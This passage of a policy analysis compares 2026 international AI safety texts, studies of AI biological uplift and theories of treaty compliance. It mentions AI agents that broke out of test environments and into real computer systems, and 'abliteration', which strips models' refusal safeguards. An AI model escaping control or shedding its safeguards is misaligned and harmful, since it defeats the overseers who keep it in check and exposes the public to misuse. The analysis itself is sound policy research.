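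The benefit is less certain for weapons misuse. When a chatbot helps a lone chemist, there is no intrusion for a foreign government to detect. The developer would have to notice the misuse and tell its own government, which would then have to decide that the case affected the other country's security.

### What the Paris signatories promised

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the November meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, and many participants joined by video. The resulting text is much longer than the Call for Control, and its signatories make promises of their own. The table shows where the main clauses of both texts fall on the ladder from "recognise" (1) to "commit" (7).

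| Text | Who is to act | Operative verb | What follows | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | companies | call for | testing before release and independent evaluation | 3 |
| Call for Control | governments and regional organisations | call for | common standards and shared incident reports | 3 |
| Call for Control | UN member states | call for | exploring an international institution | 3 |
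| Paris Call | all signatories | commit | a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | 7 |
| Paris Call | all signatories | agree | publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations | about 7 |
| Paris Call | all signatories | commit | strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | 7 |
| Paris Call | policy makers | recognise | the need for laws to clarify who answers for large-scale damage | 1 |
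| Paris Call | policy makers | commit | confidential channels for whistleblowers | 7 |
| Paris Call | developers | commit | disclosing capabilities and known risks; being able to shut models down | 7 |
| Paris Call | developers | acknowledge | the risk that users remove a model's safeguards | 1 |
| Paris Call | all signatories | recognise | the value of sharing information on serious incidents | 1 |

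The safety paragraphs of the Seoul statement never use "commit", so the change in vocabulary is large. Some governments treat "agree" as stronger still, and Portugal reserves it for treaties. But the parties who "agree" here include companies, and the text has no clause on ratification or entry into force, so it would be hard to argue that it is a treaty.

The weapons clause is part of the first commitment. The common framework would have a "particular focus on mitigating dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains". It would also address growing autonomy, misaligned models and loss of control.

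This covers more than the Seoul clause did. It includes cyberattack, as well as the nuclear and radiological misuse that the ministers had omitted, and it isn't limited to non-state actors. It is also part of a promise to build something, whereas the Seoul ministers only recognised a danger. But the signatories wrote "domains" rather than "weapons", as the states at Bletchley had done with biotechnology. They cite none of the treaties that ban such weapons, and they don't say what help from a model would count as misuse.

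The framework has no deadline, lead country or secretariat. The signatories write of the "urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results", but without a deadline outsiders cannot tell whether they are late. The promise to publish evaluations is easier to check, because outsiders can see whether standardised findings and a public repository appear. However, each signatory decides what is too sensitive to release.

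Some of the developers' promises respond directly to the summer's breakouts. The developers promise to set up mechanisms to shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". The agents that broke out had been in test environments, so rules that apply only at release would not have covered them. The Seoul ministers' frameworks had covered only commercially or publicly available models.

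The promise covers only what is "within their control". Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy that the company cannot switch off. The developers acknowledge a related danger in "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. This matters for weapons because it can remove a safeguard against questions about nerve agents. The signatories call this risk important and want to preserve the benefits of open models, but they propose no remedy.

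Incident reporting was the most obvious lesson of the summer, but the clause on it is weaker than its heading. In the heading, everyone commits to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". In the detail below, they only recognise the value of better reporting on "serious cyber and AI control incidents". That list omits CBRN, so if a company caught a customer trying to design a toxin, the case would be covered only by "other material precursor signals of serious harm".

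### From September to November

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain endorsed both texts, so the changes between the two show what these five governments would accept alongside France and the developers.

In September the proposal was for an international institution to set standards and enable verification, but in November the signatories wanted only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The November text also drops capability thresholds and the idea of convening states when a model crosses one. The signatories mention the companies' Seoul commitments among the foundations of their work but not the ministers' statement, whose threshold proposals were by then 21 months late.

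The commitment on testing also became more flexible. The leaders had asked for mandatory testing before release, with sufficient access for evaluators. The developers in Paris promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows a little outside testing could meet this commitment without changing anything.

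But the Paris Call also has advantages. A modest promise by the company that has to keep it may change more than a demanding request to somebody else, which is easy to make. The developers accepted duties on disclosure and shutdown that no leader could carry out for them, and the governments promised to protect whistleblowers, who may be the first to know when a company hides a dangerous test result.

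*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a harsher verdict from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the text lacks teeth. The criticism is fair on enforcement, because signatories would face no penalty for breaking their word and there are no shared limits on risk.

### Companies beside states

Companies and ministers signed the same text in Paris, after issuing separate texts a day apart in Seoul. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face and Cohere among the first signatories. The civil-society groups include LawZero, Bengio's organisation, so all four experts who briefed the Security Council were represented among the signatories.

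There is a practical case for addressing states and developers in one text. Only a developer can disclose what its model does or shut it down, while protecting a whistleblower from prosecution takes a state. A shared text also lets each see what the other has promised. The Paris Call sensibly gives policy makers and developers some separate duties.

The joint promises are the problem. "Policy makers, researchers and developers" are together committed to the common framework, so if it never appears, governments and companies can blame each other. Companies will also help to design the tests for their own products. They should be included because they know the technology best, but they also have the most to gain from an easy test. The clause on outside evaluators uses "appropriate" twice, which may already show the companies' influence.

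A company's signature falls outside the International Law Commission's definition of a non-binding agreement, but it could have more effect in a national court than a state's. Many countries forbid businesses to mislead customers or investors, and a public promise that a company never meant to keep might count as misleading, a risk that states don't face when they endorse a text.

Open signature also makes it hard to say exactly what the text is and who supports it. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch version of 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, making nine states. It lists nine companies instead of ten, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and no civil-society groups.

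Even the wording varies between versions. The Dutch text and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version does not. The difference is one word in an introductory paragraph and may be an oversight, but verification is the hardest subject in arms control. Treaty parties avoid this sort of doubt by agreeing on an authentic text.

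### The missing governments

Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories in Paris. Bessent took part in the discussions, so the United States had been invited. Its absence from the signatories fits the position Kratsios had taken in New York.

Three of the leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed, but the US government did not, which weakens one of the strongest clauses. The signatories commit to strict compliance with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. In the United States, the competent authority is a government that had just rejected new controls. If it sets no demanding standard, the companies have none to comply with there, though they would still have to meet the rules of other countries where they sell their models.

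Stanciuc reports that Google and Meta did not sign either. Nor did Amazon or xAI, although all four had joined the Seoul commitments. No Chinese company signed. A common evaluation framework would therefore begin without several of the firms whose models are most important to evaluate. It could still help the signatories, who can share test methods and warn one another, and other developers may adopt a method that becomes standard.

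It is hard to tell why China stayed out of both the Paris Call and the Call for Control. It had earlier stayed out of the Seoul statement, which names weapons, but endorsed the later summit declarations, which do not. That pattern could explain its absence from the Paris Call, which also names weapons, but not from the Call for Control, which names none. China's leaders may have disliked the outside evaluators, or a text begun by a Western group.

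Britain's signature is easier to explain. Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025 for neglecting national security, and the new text, from the same host, covers cyberattack, CBRN misuse and loss of control.

Fifteen of the 20 countries that endorsed the Call for Control, including Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore, were not on the Dutch list. The low number who signed may be poor evidence of how much support there was, because the list was only a day old and its signatories had met at a single event. But signing would also have required these governments to promise something themselves for the first time.

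### The five questions

| Question | Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who endorsed it? | Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, and the president of the European Commission | Six states, ten companies and four civil-society groups at first; nine states on the Dutch list of 10 November |
| Which weapons are named? | None | Misuse in the "cyber and CBRN domains", by anyone; no treaty is cited |
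| What is promised? | Almost nothing by the leaders themselves; they request testing, incident reports and work towards an institution | A common evaluation framework, published findings, shutdown mechanisms and protection for whistleblowers |
| By when? | No deadline | No deadline |
| Who checks? | Nobody yet; the proposed institution would "enable verification" | National authorities and independent evaluators check developers; nobody checks the states |

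## How risk areas are selected

Governments have named different dangers in different texts, even when many of the same governments endorsed those texts. The table compares ten of the texts. "General" means the endorsers used a broader term that includes the danger, such as "biotechnology" or "weapons of mass destruction".

| Text | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear | Cyber | Autonomous weapons | Loss of control |
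|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code for companies, October 2023 | named | named | named | named | named | not named | self-copying models only |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | not named | general | not named | not named | named | not named | named |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | named | named | not named | not named | not named | not named | named |
| Blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | general | general | general | named | not named | general | not named |
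| US–China statement, November 2024 | not named | not named | not named | named | not named | not named | not named |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | not named | not named | not named | not named | not named | not named | not named |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | not named | not named | not named | not named | not named | not named | not named |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | not named | not named | not named | not named | incidents only | not named | named |
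| Paris Call, November 2026 | named | named | named | named | named | not named | named |
| Geneva decision, November 2026 | not named | not named | not named | not named | not named | named | not named |

Biological weapons and loss of control each appear in five of the ten texts, counting general and partial mentions. Radiological weapons appear in three, always as part of a longer list or a collective term. Autonomous weapons appear only where governments were discussing armed forces.

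The forum partly determines in advance which risks a statement covers, as it did for autonomous weapons in Geneva. The AI summits are more useful for studying how risks are selected, because their hosts could have included almost any danger in the text. Five factors might explain their choices: the evidence of danger, the existence of a treaty to cite, the host's priorities, how easily governments could agree, and pressure from companies, scientists and security services.

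### What the early evidence supported

The strength of the evidence only partly explains which risks the statements name. If it were the deciding factor, they would name cyberattack most often. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government had firmer evidence on AI-assisted hacking than on AI-assisted biology, yet six months after the summit the Seoul ministers left out cyberattack and kept biology. Evidence better explains the Call for Control, which leaders published after AI agents had broken into real computer systems. But governments had been naming loss of control since 2023, when they had much less evidence for it.

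For biology, the evidence that matters is measured uplift, or how much AI adds to a person's ability to cause harm. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (June 2023), Jonas Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for studies comparing AI with ordinary internet use. No such study existed when governments met at Bletchley.

Two studies published in January 2024 tested whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. Researchers at RAND had small teams plan an attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave similar planning tasks to 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant.

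That same month a US advisory body, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, concluded that chatbots did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Aidan Peppin and others, quotes this conclusion and takes much the same view of the models then available. It adds that information alone is not enough, because an attacker still has to make, test and release the weapon.

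When ministers in Seoul named biological weapons as a risk in May 2024, controlled studies gave them little support. Measured evidence was not the reason they included these weapons. Their statement was still defensible, because it said only that AI models "could" pose severe risks, and AI was improving quickly.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

The 2024 studies tested written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the physical work. Between June and August 2025, the study offered 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour laboratory sessions each. Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to be given access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters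 that normally block dangerous biology questions.

Together, the five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

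The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but better evidence against the large effect that many people expected. Active Site, the group that ran the trial, writes in its plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the results surprised many experts.

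The smaller results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks put the average benefit at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers built that model after seeing how few people had finished, so its estimate is tentative.

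The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and beginners could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them. This supports the earlier objection to the 2022 chemistry experiment, that much of the difficulty in making weapons lies in hands-on skill.

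A real attacker would find some things harder than the participants did, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Other things would be easier, because the trial banned study at home and help from other people. The trial was careful, but its main limitation now is the age of the models. Nearly all of them dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and the leading developers had replaced them long before the end of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

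### Stronger results on paper

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used much the same generation of models and got a very different result. It gave 57 novices biology problems they could solve at a desk, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

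The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The comparison between the two groups of novices is more reliable, though participants knew which group they were in. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer.

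Most of the gap between the two studies came from the task, since the models were too similar to explain it. AI was already very good at telling a beginner what to do, but much less good at getting the beginner to do it.

In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) also found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Every leading model it tested outperformed human experts at diagnosing what had gone wrong in an experiment. The models still struggled to design plasmids, the rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

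The institute also states that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This conflicts most directly with the American trial, where heavier use made no measurable difference. But the institute gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many novices succeeded or how many would have succeeded without AI. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, slightly newer than most of those in the trial.

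Meanwhile, companies had begun to act before the question was settled. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. According to Zhang and colleagues, one reason was the company's own trial, in which novices did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was past its threshold, though it had not concluded that it definitely was. OpenAI took the same precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, while acknowledging that it had no definitive proof the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The 2026 edition of the international scientific report notes that several developers did the same.

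These decisions reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 Amodei had to persuade senators that later models would probably become dangerous, but by 2025 developers were adding safeguards because they couldn't show their models were safe enough without them.

The risk may also be shifting from beginners to experts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can carry out some biological design work, whereas earlier models only explained how to use the tools. An expert could use these agents to try far more designs than before. None of the trials above tested experts using agents in a laboratory, so the best evidence is about people who may not be the most worrying attackers.

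### Thin evidence and precaution

Critics argue that governments chose biological risk on thin evidence and that the choice suits large AI companies. The first claim was largely true in 2023 and 2024. Two years after the Bletchley summit, the British government came close to saying so. Its press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the debate on what AI can do as "often driven by speculation and a lack of rigorous evidence", although this referred to AI in general.

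The part of the argument about companies rests on who gains. A focus on danger from terrorists draws attention away from the harm that ordinary products do to customers. Large companies can pay for biological testing that small ones would struggle to afford. Rules built around this danger would burden open models most, because users can cheaply remove their safeguards, as the British institute found. Clément Delangue, whose company hosts such models, had an obvious interest when he warned the Security Council against fear-based stories, but the executives sitting beside him had obvious interests too.

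Some evidence suggests that companies do not warn about these risks purely out of self-interest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the largest developers, helped to fund the laboratory trial and had a seat on its advisory board, yet the trial's main result weakened the case for alarm. Strict filters also annoy paying customers, because people who work on vaccines ask the same questions that the filters are meant to block. Companies may both believe the warning and benefit from it, and the public record is not enough to tell the two motives apart.

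When critics say the evidence is thin, the usual reply is that governments must prevent rare catastrophes before they have proof. Here the proof could be an attack, and nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* adds that experts keep key evidence about attackers and the technical obstacles they face confidential to prevent misuse, and that fast progress on tests had made large-scale risks from near-future models increasingly hard to rule out.

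The appeal to secret evidence is fair but should carry limited weight, because outsiders can't distinguish strong secret evidence from weak. A better argument is the general one that how much evidence a government needs depends on what it proposes to do. The Seoul ministers recognised a danger and planned to work on thresholds, which imposed almost no burden and needed only a plausible case. A law that kept useful models off the market would need much stronger evidence.

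Precaution can't explain the choice of biology over other uncertain dangers without a further premise, that a pathogen can spread from person to person and kill far more people than the attacker ever meets. This is a good reason to put biology first, but it doesn't apply to nerve agents, which don't spread that way. The Seoul ministers still gave chemical weapons the same rank in the same sentence. The University of Cambridge overview *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes a middle position that fits the trials fairly well. It suggests that AI may not transform the danger but could gradually reduce the practical skill needed as biotechnology becomes more automated.

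### Treaties, hosts and easy sentences

Drafters seem to have chosen which dangers to name first, then used existing law to help word them. The CWC and BWC might explain why ministers named chemical and biological weapons together, but the ministers could also have cited law for the two dangers they left out, since Resolution 1540 also covers nuclear weapons and a 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism covers radioactive material. Loss of control appears in as many texts as biological weapons do, although no treaty covers it. The signatories of the Paris Call named all four CBRN dangers without citing any of the treaties.

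The host's priorities help explain which risks a declaration covers. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations both kept largely to the subjects their hosts had chosen. Whoever writes the first draft sets the subjects that other governments debate, and few of those governments will spend much effort on adding a missing one.

But a host's priorities can change. Under Emmanuel Macron, France co-chaired the Paris summit, whose statement named no weapon. Twenty-one months later, still under Macron, it launched the Paris Call, which named CBRN misuse. The agents' break-ins happened between the two meetings, and the second meeting was much smaller.

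Britain will have another chance to set the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda. The group includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so Britain will have to deal with governments it largely did not need to rely on for the Paris Call. British officials already call the global agreement they want "AI for Good", according to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons* (2026).

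Ease of agreement only partly explains which risks states select. It surely helped in Seoul, since no government defends a terrorist's access to nerve agents, and it helped with the US–China statement on nuclear weapons. But the sentence from Seoul did not survive in Paris and New Delhi, even though nearly every endorser there had already renounced chemical weapons. Autonomous weapons, meanwhile, have stayed on the agenda in Geneva although governments find them very hard to agree on.

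Ease of agreement therefore affects which dangers stay in a statement more than which dangers are proposed. Once someone has proposed a danger, drafters tend to keep the part that nobody opposes and soften the part that might lead to controls. For weapons, they keep the threat from terrorists and soften the role of AI models.

### Who presses the issue now

A few chemists, biosecurity experts and company executives were the first to press governments on AI and weapons, in the two years before the Bletchley summit. Security services have publicly joined them since autumn 2026.

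The annual speeches of Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, show this change. In October 2025 he said that AI acting without human control could one day pose a security threat, and that terrorists were using AI for propaganda and to study targets (Insurance Journal, 2025). A year later he said the greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons or even new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He still described AI itself as a risk.

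McCallum added that this had not happened yet. He worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" if governments failed to put effective guardrails in place, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). The term "uplift" in his speech came from researchers' trials. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre at MI5, which draws on the AI Security Institute and other agencies.

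On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, told a conference in Qatar that her agency was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks". As examples, she cited AI that speeds up access to, or development of, "chemical, biological or autonomous weapons". She also asked developers to let outsiders test their systems.

Uplift only matters if somebody wants to use it, and intelligence agencies may know who is trying, which the trials cannot show. But neither chief published a case of a terrorist group getting close to a biological weapon with AI, and McCallum's account suggests that there wasn't one. The nearest public evidence comes from a company, Anthropic. Its September report flagged five uses of its Claude models for biological work with potential weapons applications between December 2025 and August 2026, without claiming that the users meant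 harm, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

The warnings are also less independent than they look. The British institute tests models in partnership with the companies, and MI5's new centre relies partly on the institute. Metreweli said of her own agency, "we're with the labs" (quoted from the Associated Press in Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI*, 2026). Close contact gives officials better information, but it also means that a company, an institute and a spy chief may all be repeating a judgement drawn from the same few test results.

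Companies continue to press the issue. In June 2026 large technology companies and biotechnology experts asked for stronger regulation, mainly because they were worried about synthetic DNA, according to Euronews' *Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could hand bioweapons to bad actors* (2026). Such regulation would put at least part of the burden on firms that make DNA to order instead of on AI developers. Screening those orders is sensible regardless of one's view of chatbots, since an attacker needs materials as well as advice. Amodei's later proposal for a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons put the subject before the Security Council.

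On 13 September 2026, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, spoke at a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Russia. He urged the other leaders to "listen carefully" to warnings from the developers of the most powerful AI systems, and listed help with biological weapons among the dangers. He then proposed that BRICS set up a mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *South African President Warns of Dangers of Using AI* (2026).

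The proposal partly addresses the complaint about company influence, because Ramaphosa took the warning from developers but wanted someone else to check it. It also shows how little one leader's concern can change a text. BRICS leaders had adopted their joint declaration the day before he spoke. Eight days later, South Africa endorsed the Call for Control, which does not mention biological weapons.

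On 15 September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry how China assessed the risk that AI could be used to make biological weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China gives equal weight to development and security, guards against misuse and supports the UN as the main channel for governance, and that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone. He pointed to an AI safety framework, published by Chinese authorities the day before, that included an updated classification of risks. He did not mention biological weapons in the answer reported by the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026).

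Chinese officials do see a danger. The first edition of the same framework, from 2024, warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The subject is acceptable in a domestic document that Chinese authorities control, but naming it abroad would have meant taking up a question that American executives had raised, when some of them were also calling for slower development of frontier AI.

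### Openings and gatekeepers

Political scientists have studied why some problems reach a government's agenda while others, just as serious, do not. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on interviews in Washington to argue that three processes develop largely independently of one another: people come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood changes. An issue advances when all three coincide, usually briefly and usually because a persistent advocate has been waiting to connect them.

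The Bletchley summit fits this account well. Chatbots had made AI a public problem, the White House commitments supplied a ready list of risks to test for, and the British prime minister wanted to host a summit. By the New Delhi summit the problem was no smaller, but the work on thresholds had produced nothing for leaders to adopt, and the host wanted to discuss other subjects. The break-ins of 2026 then created an opening to put loss of control on the agenda. Supporters of action on CBRN misuse used the same opening to get their subject into the Paris Call, although no biological incident had occurred.

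Kingdon's account is easier to apply after an event than before it, because almost any outcome can be described as an opening that someone took or missed. It does make one useful prediction here, which is that the next weapons clause is more likely to follow a shock or a change of host than a new laboratory trial.

Charli Carpenter's *"Lost" Causes* (2014) examines why some causes never get taken up. She studied the organisations at the centre of campaigns on weapons and human security. Smaller groups bring them far more causes than they can support. Once a central organisation adopts an issue, others treat it as serious, but without that backing even a strong case tends to make little progress. In one of her examples, a few academics warned about autonomous weapons for years with little effect, until Human Rights Watch took up the subject in 2012 and a large campaign formed within months.

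Large developers and government testing institutes hold a similarly central position in the AI summits because they have the models, the money for trials and access to officials. They built teams and tests for biological risks. Radiological weapons have no comparable sponsor, which may explain why they appear in texts only as the "R" in CBRN, though this is only an inference from the table.

Carpenter's account also suggests why the texts on companies' models leave out autonomous weapons. Disarmament campaigners raise the issue, but they work in Geneva and want a treaty on armies, while the groups around the AI summits mostly study misuse by individuals. Metreweli's list is unusual because it puts autonomous weapons beside chemical and biological ones. If Britain took that list to the G20, governments would have to discuss autonomous weapons, which they are buying, in the same text as chemical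 and biological weapons, which they have renounced.

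## Whether the statements change what states and companies do

A government can comply with a statement, keeping every promise in it, without changing anything it does. The statement is effective only if it leads governments to behave differently. For example, the Seoul ministers committed to promoting AI education, and a country whose schools already taught the subject complied without doing anything new.

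### Why high compliance can mislead

By the early 1990s, several scholars had found that states usually keep their treaties, even when nobody punishes violations. They concluded that most violations come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that advice, money and openness address them better than sanctions do. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) took the finding seriously but rejected the conclusion.

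States rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so a good compliance record may only mean that they promised little. "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" illustrates the problem with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need to rehearse. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals make no difference. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, just as states choose agreements they expect to keep.

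Downs and colleagues look at the depth of cooperation, meaning how much an agreement requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. Nobody can observe that alternative, so they estimate it from the situation at the time of signing or the trend before signing. By this test, the nuclear arms agreements of the 1970s were shallow. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed a 40% increase in land-based missiles with multiple warheads, and its limits closely matched what both sides already planned to build.

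Deeper agreements need more enforcement because they make cheating more tempting. In a numerical example with two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, Downs and colleagues calculate that the threat of two rounds of retaliation deters cheating on an agreed cut of 5%. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. A long record of keeping shallow agreements is therefore poor evidence that states would keep deeper ones.

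Downs and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has exceptions. The treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts in missiles and armies with little provision for enforcement, though the Soviet system was collapsing and the cuts might have happened anyway.

### One clause from Seoul

In their Statement of Intent of 21 May 2024, leaders at the AI Seoul Summit declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" to advance the science of AI safety. Compliance is easy to establish because six months later, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco and launched the network.

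The clause was effective only if events would have gone differently without it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself in its mission statement as "affirming and building on" the Seoul text, which is an unusually direct link between a statement and an event. But officials tend to cite their leaders' words whatever their reasons for acting. Britain's institute had existed since November 2023, and Britain and Canada announced a partnership on AI safety science in the same month as the summit. Without the clause, the institutes would probably have continued to make agreements in pairs. The clause may have given them a common forum sooner and with more members. One member was Kenya, whose president was not among the leaders behind the text.

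The leaders kept this promise fully, and it probably had some effect. But it was easy to keep, because an institute gives up very little by sharing its test methods and no government gains by staying out. Keeping it therefore does not show whether the leaders would keep a harder promise.

### What the G7 scores measure

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has reported every year since 1996 on whether G7 members keep their summit promises. The latest report, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), covers 20 of the 148 promises that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. Analysts search public sources for what each member did over the following year. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The average was +0.61, which the group converts to 80% on a scale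 where 0 counts as 50%. The scores for the 2023 and 2024 summits were 96% and 92%.

Two of the 20 promises were mainly about AI, one on helping small businesses adopt it and the other on using it in energy systems. Members scored 88% on each. Neither promise was about weapons, and the AI promise in the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) was about work. The sample is also small, since Scott, in *G7 France*, counts 70 technology promises from the 2025 summit, just over two-thirds of them on AI.

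The scores fit the idea that governments comply most with promises that are easy to keep. All G7 members got full marks for "taking actions that support biological diversity" and for promoting investment in quantum technology, promises that a large government would find hard to break. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with minimum criteria for a market based on standards, and no member fully complied. An earlier AI promise was even easier to keep than the one on biodiversity. According to the G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020), the leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI".

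Like the minerals roadmap, the Seoul plan for risk thresholds called for a product by a set date. The ministers would probably have scored 0 on the Toronto scale for collaborating without producing any proposals, and readers would have seen that score as "50%".

The method has other weaknesses. The group chooses which promises to score, its analysts can only use public evidence, and a year is a short time in which to judge a slow project. Above all, the scores don't measure effectiveness, though they measure compliance fairly consistently. A member gets the same +1 for a programme it had funded before the summit as for one it started because of the summit.

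### Promises that could be counted

A closer precedent is the four Nuclear Security Summits that US president Barack Obama began in 2010 and ended in 2016. They also concerned terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and produced non-binding texts. The leaders' joint communiqués contained "voluntary, caveated recommendations", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. But governments also pledged specific national actions, called "house gifts", such as sending weapons-usable uranium back to its supplier. Groups of states made joint pledges called "gift baskets". At the next summit, governments reported on their progress.

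Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, counted more than 935 commitments by 53 countries, an average of 18 each. The White House (2016) counted over 260 national commitments at the first three summits and reported that states had carried out more than three-quarters of them. Cann (2012), in *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation*, found about 80% of the 2010 pledges complete within two years. The totals differ so much that they are presumably based on different definitions of a commitment.

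Some of this success came from easy promises. Cann found that governments had completed some of their pledges before the 2010 summit met. *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey 2016) explains that many projects were already in progress and lacked only final approval. Tobey had helped run the American nuclear security programmes under the previous president, when they were already converting research reactors to run without weapons-usable fuel. Worldwide, conversions fell from 18 in the five years before 2009 to 9 in the next five, partly because the remaining reactors were harder to convert.

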